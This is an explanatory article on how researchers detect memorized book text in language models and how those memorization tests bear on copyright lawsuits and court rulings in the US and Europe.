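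|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 53.9% | 54.5% |
| 4 | 55.6% | 62.0% |
| 16 | 73.2% | 81.3% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% |

Text went from almost undetectable with one copy in the training data to almost always detectable with 64. In the earlier OLMo 2 experiment with matched documents, a single exposure was also hard to detect without comparing the model to an identical one that had not processed the text.

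A passage must appear more times in the training data for a model to reproduce it exactly than for its probability to rise measurably. Wei and colleagues inserted Wikipedia passages into the training data of an 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, and found a statistically significant rise in probability with four copies. A test that required the model to reproduce the text showed a difference only with 16 or more. A researcher who can read only the model's output will therefore miss some books that could be detected from the probabilities.

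Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) used much longer texts in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*. They trained models of three sizes on 83 billion tokens, about 2% of which came from Project Gutenberg. They used 500 sequences of 8,192 tokens at each of several levels of repetition, up to 128. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each sequence and checked how far it could continue without an error. The table shows the longest exact continuation in tokens and, in brackets, how many of the 500 sequences reached it.

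| Model | 8 copies | 16 copies | 32 copies | 64 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1B | none | 50 (1) | 3,000 (1) | 5,000 (1) | 7,000 (1) |
| 3B | none | 500 (4) | 7,000 (1) | 7,000 (3) | 8,000 (3) |
| 8B | 50 (2) | 5,000 (2) | 8,000 (46) | 8,000 (131) | 8,000 (248) |

When the training data contained fewer than eight copies of a sequence, no model reproduced even 50 tokens of it. With 128 copies, the 8B model reproduced about 8,000 tokens, or some 6,000 words, from almost half of the sequences. The smaller models were trained on the same text the same number of times, but reproduced that much from at most three sequences.

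A model sometimes reproduces a text that seems to occur only once or twice in its training data. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) examines some of these cases for Pythia 6.9B. A copy of the model saved before training reached the text could already produce it or something very close. Either the training data contained other copies that a search for exact strings missed, or the text was predictable enough for the model to produce without having seen it. These cases are therefore poor evidence that a model can memorize a text from one exposure.

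Wei and colleagues also compared popular Project Gutenberg books (more than 5,000 downloads) with unpopular ones (fewer than 100). They expected the models to memorize the popular books better because more web pages in the training data would discuss them. When the number of copies was equal, the 1B model showed no noticeable difference and the 8B model only a slight one. Popularity probably helps a model memorize a book's wording mainly because popular books have more copies in the training data. This may not hold for the missing-name test, because a model can learn characters' names from discussions of a book without seeing any of its sentences.

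These results make some of the low scores on Books3 less surprising. One pass over the Pile includes Books3 one and a half times, and Pythia was trained for roughly one pass, so an obscure novel would have appeared once or twice. That little exposure was close to undetectable in the Hubble experiment. This is also consistent with Jia and Nagaraj's larger Books3 effect for obscure books, because an average over thousands of titles can reveal a change too small to detect in any one.

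### Size, dilution and timing

How much of a book a model retains depends on the amount of training text and the size of the model, as well as the number of copies. Wei and colleagues inserted the same passages equally often into 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of text, and the model trained on the larger amount memorized less on nearly every measure. Their 8B model needed fewer copies than their 1B model to memorize a passage.

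When a text appears during training also matters. In another set of 1B models, Wei and colleagues inserted the passages during only part of the training. When all the copies fell in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. Saved copies of the model from earlier in training showed that it forgets such passages if they stop appearing. When all the copies fell in the last quarter, the model retained more than when they were spread over the whole run. Two models trained on the same file the same number of times could therefore get very different scores.

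Controlled experiments measured the effects of repetition, size, dilution and timing, but only in models with at most 8 billion parameters, trained on at most 500 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and its largest versions have many times more parameters. Using the experiments to estimate how many copies of a text such a model needs in its training data is guesswork. The model's size should lower that number, while the quantity of other text should raise it.

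There is less direct evidence about two other choices, the number of passes over the data and the removal of duplicates. An extra pass adds one more copy of everything, so it should make a book easier to detect. Xu and colleagues tested many passes only in an extreme case, where they trained a 1B model for 80 passes on only 10,000 book sequences. Removing duplicates should make a book harder to detect, and Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which it reduced the privacy risks of memorization. How much it lowers a particular novel's score has to be inferred. Software that deletes a second copy of an e-book may leave hundreds of quotations from the book in reviews and study guides.

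The Llama family shows why such inferences are risky. Meta used about ten times as much text for Llama 3 as for Llama 1, which should have diluted every book, but coverage of most well-known books rose steeply. Meta may have added copies, made more passes over the books or placed them later in training. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they can observe only the combined result.

Developers can also suppress the trace directly. The Swiss AI Initiative deliberately repeated Project Gutenberg passages in the training data of its open model, Apertus, to measure memorization. According to *Apertus* (2025), neither the 8B nor the 70B version could recite these passages, even those that appeared 128 times. The researchers had used Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens when adjusting the parameters. They skipped about 0.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, or one in 50, so a 50-token suffix contains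 on average one token that the model was never trained to predict at that point.

Goldfish loss may not be the only cause. The training data was about 180 times as large as in Xu and colleagues' experiment. In the 70B run, the test passages also stopped appearing after 12 trillion tokens, and training on the remaining 3 trillion may have weakened the model's memorization of them. Whatever the causes, a standard extraction test on Apertus would wrongly suggest that the passages had never been in its training data.

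### How the question affects the answer

Sometimes a model has retained a text, but the researcher's prompt doesn't elicit it. For a few books, Cooper and colleagues varied the prefix length from 25 to 800 tokens instead of using their usual 50. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token ones, so the standard test had missed most of what the model had retained of the novel.

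Some text cannot be extracted even with a longer prefix. Cooper and colleagues found that coverage of every book began to level off as they lengthened the prefix. *Harry Potter* reached almost 100%, but *Beloved*, Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her* and Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* seemed likely to level off below that. In Coates's book, a stretch of about 45,000 characters mostly could not be extracted at any prefix length. The 8B version of Llama 3.1 could not reproduce most of the book with any prefix.

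To check whether the extra text simply made the suffix easier to guess, the researchers tested the same prefix lengths on Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, which came out after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from the book's copyright notice, coverage stayed at 0% at every length. Across about 62,000 windows, the highest probability with a long prefix was around 10<sup>−16</sup>, or one in 10 quadrillion. The rise for *Beloved* is therefore good evidence of memorization, and the model may also have memorized parts of other books that score low at 50 tokens. Checking them would take much more computation, because each window would contain 850 tokens instead of 100.

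One reason short prefixes fail may be that they rarely come from the start of a training window. Developers cut training text into windows of several thousand tokens, and Xu and colleagues found that the models they tested recalled a text best when the prefix came from the very start of a window. Recall dropped sharply when the prefix began even 64 tokens later, and longer prefixes recovered only part of the loss. Someone testing a published novel doesn't know where the developer cut it, so nearly all the prefixes will come from inside a window. The effect may be smaller for real books. Each of Xu and colleagues' sequences filled one window exactly, so all its copies started at the same point in a window, whereas copies of a novel from different websites would not.

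Text placed before the prefix can also change the result. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested this on three instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took 50,000 passages of web text from the Pile and measured the probability of a 32-token suffix after the prefix alone, after a related document followed by the prefix, and after an unrelated document followed by the prefix. They counted a passage as exposed if its suffix had a probability above about one in nine million.

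Most exposed passages stayed exposed whatever came before them. Nearly all the passages that changed status were close to the threshold, and the added document pushed more of them below it than above. A related document tended to lower the probability more than an unrelated one, at least with short prefixes. With longer prefixes, the surrounding text mattered less and the number of exposed passages grew. For Llama 3 8B, 318 passages crossed the threshold under at least one condition with a 32-token prefix, and 858 did with a 128-token prefix.

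The threshold corresponds to an average of about 61% per token. Satvaty and colleagues did not check it against unseen text, so some of the exposed passages may be predictable boilerplate, and they tested no books. The comparison between conditions is still informative because each passage serves as its own control. In a side experiment, they put the prefix inside the format that chat software uses, so that the model had to reply to the text instead of continuing it. Measured memorization fell substantially in all three models. This may be the most relevant result for anyone testing a commercial chatbot, because many commercial services use such a format for every request.

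### Adding up weak signals across a whole book

A test might detect a whole book even if no single passage stands out. Training may have made thousands of the book's tokens slightly more probable, and a researcher could try to detect the sum of these small changes. In *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2023) tried this on OpenLLaMA, an open model with known training data.

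They ran the model over each whole book and recorded the probability it gave every token. A common word like "the" gets a high probability in any book, so they adjusted each value for how common the token is, and also for the highest probability the model gave any token at that point. They then summarized the distribution of the adjusted values for each book and trained a separate program, a classifier, to tell from these summaries which books had been in the training data.

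The classifier ranked a randomly chosen training book above a randomly chosen book outside the training data 85.6% of the time. When set to wrongly flag 10% of the books outside the training data, it correctly flagged 64.4% of the training books. For scientific papers, the figures were much lower, at 67.8% and 19.5%. Meeus and colleagues assumed that the model had processed each training book exactly once, so a single exposure seemed to be enough for detection.

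They have since added a footnote to the paper acknowledging that the high accuracy may come from differences between the two groups of books instead of memorization. The training books were in Project Gutenberg's collection when OpenLLaMA's training data was gathered, and the others were added later. Books that volunteers digitized at different times may differ in period, subject or formatting. A classifier could learn those differences and score well even on a model that was never trained on the books.

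The same problem affected WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark that compares Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's training cutoff. Wei and colleagues recount that later researchers could separate the two groups using only clues such as dates. When others used random samples of Pythia's training data and of text held back from it, most detection methods did only slightly better than chance. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the inserted passages at random, and their best method reached only 54.5% for passages inserted once.

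However, that figure is for passages of about 1,000 characters, and a novel contains hundreds of them. As a rough estimate, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, 54.5% corresponds to a shift of 0.16 standard deviations. Averaging the scores of 100 independent passages would make that shift ten times as large relative to the noise and raise the figure to about 87%.

But passages from one book are not independent, because some authors are easier to predict than others throughout. Suppose a fifth of the variation in scores comes from such differences between books. Averaging over more passages would not remove that variation, so the result would never rise much above 60%, however long the book. Meeus and colleagues got a similar figure, 56% at best, when they extended standard sentence-level methods to whole books. Pooling passages would work much better if the researcher knew how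 predictable the book would have been to the same model if that book had been left out of its training data, but hardly anyone outside the developer can find that out.

### How far a null result should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little a failed test can mean. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the book was in the training data. Let *s* be the chance that the test detects a book that was in the data, and *f* the chance that it wrongly flags one that was not. After a test that finds nothing, the probability becomes:

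$$P(\text{in the data} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

All the inputs here are assumptions. If π is 50%, *f* is 1% and *s* is 11%, the probability that the book was in the training data after a negative test is 0.445 ÷ (0.445 + 0.495), or about 47%. The 11% is based on Llama 3.1 70B, for which 11 of the 100 random Books3 titles had coverage of at least 2%. The test would therefore barely change the estimate of an author who started at 50%. An author who started at 90%, perhaps because the developer was known to use pirate libraries, would end at 89%.

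A more sensitive test would justify a bigger change. These figures again start from 50% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Assumed chance of detecting a book that was in the data | Probability after finding nothing |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 50% |
| 11% | 47% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 9% |

It is hard to know which row applies to a particular book and model. The first row is reasonable for an obscure novel and a small model. A detection rate of 90% might suit a public-domain classic and a model as large as Llama 3.1 70B, but a book's fame alone does not justify assuming that rate, since the same model has very low coverage of *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*.

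## What have these tests contributed to copyright disputes?

By late August 2026, more than 100 pending lawsuits accused generative AI companies of infringing copyright, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has represented Meta and Anthropic in the two American cases described below, though he had no clients as of July 2026. A. Feder Cooper, who led much of the research on passage probabilities, worked for Microsoft until December 2025.

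### Three legal questions

Cooper and colleagues divide the disputes into three questions:

- Is training a model on copyrighted books fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission?
- Is the finished model itself a copy of the books, or a derivative work (a new work based on an older one, such as a translation)?
- Do the model's outputs infringe copyright?

The tests contribute least to the first question. A developer has to copy a book to train on it, whether or not the model retains any of the text. Lemley and Cooper note that defendants concede this copying and defend it as fair use. A missing-name test then adds little, because at best it suggests that the book was in the training data. For *Sandman Slim*, the court's ruling is much better evidence of training than the tests, which found almost nothing. A test could still help an author decide whether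 to sue a developer that has disclosed nothing.

The second and third questions depend on what a model retained and what it will output, which the two sides dispute. Authors who sue tend to call a model a giant copy machine that stores their books and recombines them. Companies reply that a model contains only "statistical correlations", as Anthropic put it in a case brought by music publishers, and that memorization is a rare bug.

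The results for individual titles fit neither description. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of *1984* but very little of most of the books it was tested on, which would be strange if the model were a store of copies. A model does consist of learned probabilities, as the companies say, but that is compatible with copying, because the probabilities for a memorized passage favour one continuation so strongly that the text can be recovered from them.

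### Can a model be a copy of a book?

The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", in a form stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it for more than a "transitory duration". A computer file qualifies. Lemley and Cooper argue that American courts have never had to decide whether a work is fixed in something that produces it on only some attempts.

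*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and James Grimmelmann, 2024) argues for a broad reading of the Act. Because the Act covers objects from which a work "can be" reproduced, even a small probability of reproduction is enough, provided it is too high to be a coincidence. This is close to the scientific standard for memorization. Combined with the thresholds later set using matched books, this reading could cover passages that no user would ever see.

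Lemley and Cooper now expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only where the work is easy to extract. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* would probably count as copied in Llama 3.1 70B. So would *1984*, since the model generated hundreds of pages of it almost word for word from the first sentence. *Sandman Slim* would not count, at least with current methods.

The hard cases are books that a model reproduces only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that the model contains no copy of these books. They reason that if one attempt in 1,000 produces a book's text, it would be odd to say that the other 999 outputs were also stored in the model, and they see little reason to treat the one match differently. They compare such a model to Microsoft Word, which contains every letter needed for *Hamlet*, although a user would still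 have to write the play.

Lemley and Cooper acknowledge a weakness in this argument. How easily a user can extract a book depends partly on the software, since a search for the most probable continuation can find some low-probability passages on the first attempt. Under this standard, a model that contains no copy in the legal sense today could contain one next year, with the same parameters, if someone invented a better search method. They accept that the answer will change with the research and call the rule they predict unsatisfying as policy.

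Lemley and Cooper wrongly state that, given 50 tokens from anywhere in *Harry Potter* or *1984*, Llama 3.1 70B has a probability of over 95% of producing the next 50 exactly. In Cooper and colleagues' own measurements, passages with a probability of at least 50% cover only 43% of *Harry Potter*, and passages with a probability of at least 25% cover only 54% of *1984*. Lemley and Cooper may have confused probability with coverage, since passages with a probability of at least 0.1% cover 96% of *Harry Potter*. Their conclusion about that novel still holds, because the model did generate nearly all of it. But a judge who relied on the 95% figure would greatly overestimate how reliably the model reproduces a given passage.

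Cooper and colleagues also argue that a model may be a derivative work of a few books. A derivative work must include a substantial amount of the original's protected expression, but not the whole original. On their evidence, Llama 3.1 70B may meet this requirement for *Harry Potter*. An author could not rely on the coverage figure alone, because it can include copyright notices and quotations from other writers.

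American courts have generally rejected the claim that a model is a derivative work of everything it was trained on. In 2023, the judge in a case that authors brought against Meta called it "nonsensical". A narrower claim about particular books would need evidence for each title, which the passage tests can provide.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, reject any inference from memorization, a technical property of a learning system, to copying in the legal sense. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a second system supplies much of what appears. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no second system, because the model generates the text itself. They have some sympathy for the proposed rule but doubt that it reflects current American law. The US Copyright Office takes nearly the opposite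 view, that anything contained in a model's parameters is a fixed copy, but Lemley and Cooper say it cited no case in support.

### Fair use and the scale of the risk

A developer whose model contains a copy can still argue fair use. If the model uses the memorized text only to help produce new writing, the copy is an intermediate step, much like the copies made for training. Cooper and colleagues consider this argument strong when the model never outputs the text, but weaker when a company distributes the model, because the product then includes the memorized text.

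Cooper and colleagues also see a difference from the case in which a court allowed Google to scan books for its search service. The court dismissed the risk that hackers would steal the scans from Google's internal database. But users can recover parts of some books directly from a language model, though the researchers doubt that many people would pirate a book this way.

Developers' potential liability is large. If Llama 3.1 70B is an infringing copy of *Harry Potter*, each download could count as another infringing distribution, and users downloaded the model from Hugging Face 105,029 times in May 2025 alone. Courts can award up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each infringed work and can order the destruction of infringing copies.

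This could leave the developer of an open-weight model worse off than a competitor whose closed model has memorized the same books. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for that difference. Outsiders can also collect evidence more easily against the open developer, because they can test its model directly.

A developer might also argue that a copy is too trivial to count if extracting it takes 1,000 attempts. Lemley and Cooper think courts could accept this, although it would extend existing law. But if a million people each entered the opening of a passage that the model completes 0.1% of the time, about 1,000 of them would get the rest. Few people, though, have a reason to type 50 tokens of a novel into a chatbot.

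### Why memorization is a poor basis for a class action

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of a large group that shares legal and factual issues. Cooper and colleagues argue that claims about memorization are unlikely to qualify, because the facts differ from book to book. Even among three books by Ta-Nehisi Coates, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage ranges from zero to 14.3%. Proof that the model memorized one author's novel is not evidence that it memorized another's, and the results for both books could differ in another model.

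Computation is probably not the main obstacle. Cooper and colleagues' experiments averaged about 3.4 hours on one AI chip for each book and model. At that rate, testing one model on all of Books3 would take about 76 years on a single chip, or four weeks on 1,000 chips. Testing a model with 70 billion parameters would take longer than average, but a large company could afford it. The results would separate authors whose books show evidence of memorization from those whose books do not, which would give a court a reason to refuse to treat them as one class.

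This objection does not apply to every kind of copyright claim. Whether a company downloaded a collection of pirated books is a question about its conduct and records, and much of the answer is the same for every author in the collection.

### What the courts have decided

In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court for Northern California ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta* that Meta's training on the books of 13 authors was fair use. Neither side's expert could get Llama to output more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the authors' books. Mondaq's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* attributes this to extra training Meta used to stop its models from reproducing text. The authors argued that Llama's ability to reproduce snippets harmed the market for their books, and that Meta had reduced their chances of selling licences for AI training. Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers",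 according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*.

The ruling's 50-word limit fits most of the passage-probability results, because those tests look for only about 37 words at a time. But Llama 3.1 70B reproduced most of "The Case for Reparations", an essay in a book by the plaintiff Coates. The experts may have tested different versions of Llama or used different prompts. The limit therefore describes the evidence in that case, and other versions or methods may produce much more. In a passage quoted by the Authors Guild, Chhabria also wrote that the ruling affects only the 13 authors because the case was not a class action.

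In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided the same month, Judge William Alsup assumed for the purposes of the ruling that Anthropic's models had memorized all the training copies, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) reports. He still found that training was fair use, because the authors had challenged only what went into the models. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, confirms that they did not allege that Claude had given users any infringing text. A test showing memorization could not have helped them on this point. Alsup ruled against Anthropic over the pirated books it kept in a central library, but that issue did not depend on what any model had memorized.

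Lemley and Cooper write that no American court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of a work it memorized. In May 2026, in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, a federal court in New York dismissed the related claim that a model's outputs were derivative works simply because the model had been trained on the originals.

Two European courts reached opposite conclusions in November 2025. A Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, and found that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. The High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs owned by Getty Images. Its judgment includes the statement that the model's parameters "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images.

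The two rulings do not necessarily conflict, because they involved different laws, models and evidence. According to Haviv and colleagues, the Munich court relied heavily on computer science research and the London court on expert testimony. Neither ruling settles much about novels. Song lyrics are short and widely copied online, so a model is more likely to memorize an entire song than an entire ordinary book. The Munich decision was also under appeal when Lemley and Cooper wrote their article.

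### Judging the evidence

Cooper and colleagues say in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that people involved in lawsuits now often cite papers on memorization. The researchers hope their work will help courts evaluate expert testimony. Under their standard, an expert who claims that a model memorized a book must also present results for matched control text.

Courts should be just as careful when an expert fails to extract anything, because the failure does not rule out memorization. But the failure would be relevant under Lemley and Cooper's legal standard, because it suggests that the text is hard to extract.

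Another fair use question is whether people could use the output instead of buying the book. Xinyue Liu and colleagues claim in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that their outputs "could well substitute for the source works". Separately from the dispute over five-word matches, Cooper disagrees because the high coverage scores come from fragments scattered through many outputs. Putting the fragments in order would require a copy of the book, as did writing the prompts. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost at least $11,500 for 81 books, or about $140 per book, far more than most novels cost.

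Cooper worries that authors could file a lawsuit based partly on a misunderstanding of these scores. The sliding-window figures would also be poor evidence that a model can substitute for a book, because every window starts with real text from the book. The regenerated *Harry Potter* novel is much stronger evidence.

The longest matches in Liu and colleagues' study show that models can reproduce text from some books, but an author whose book was not tested would still need evidence about that book. Some rights holders see the matter as much simpler. The Freelance's *Once more, with feeling* calls the companies' claim that they make no copies "false" and says that the study "ought to settle the issue".
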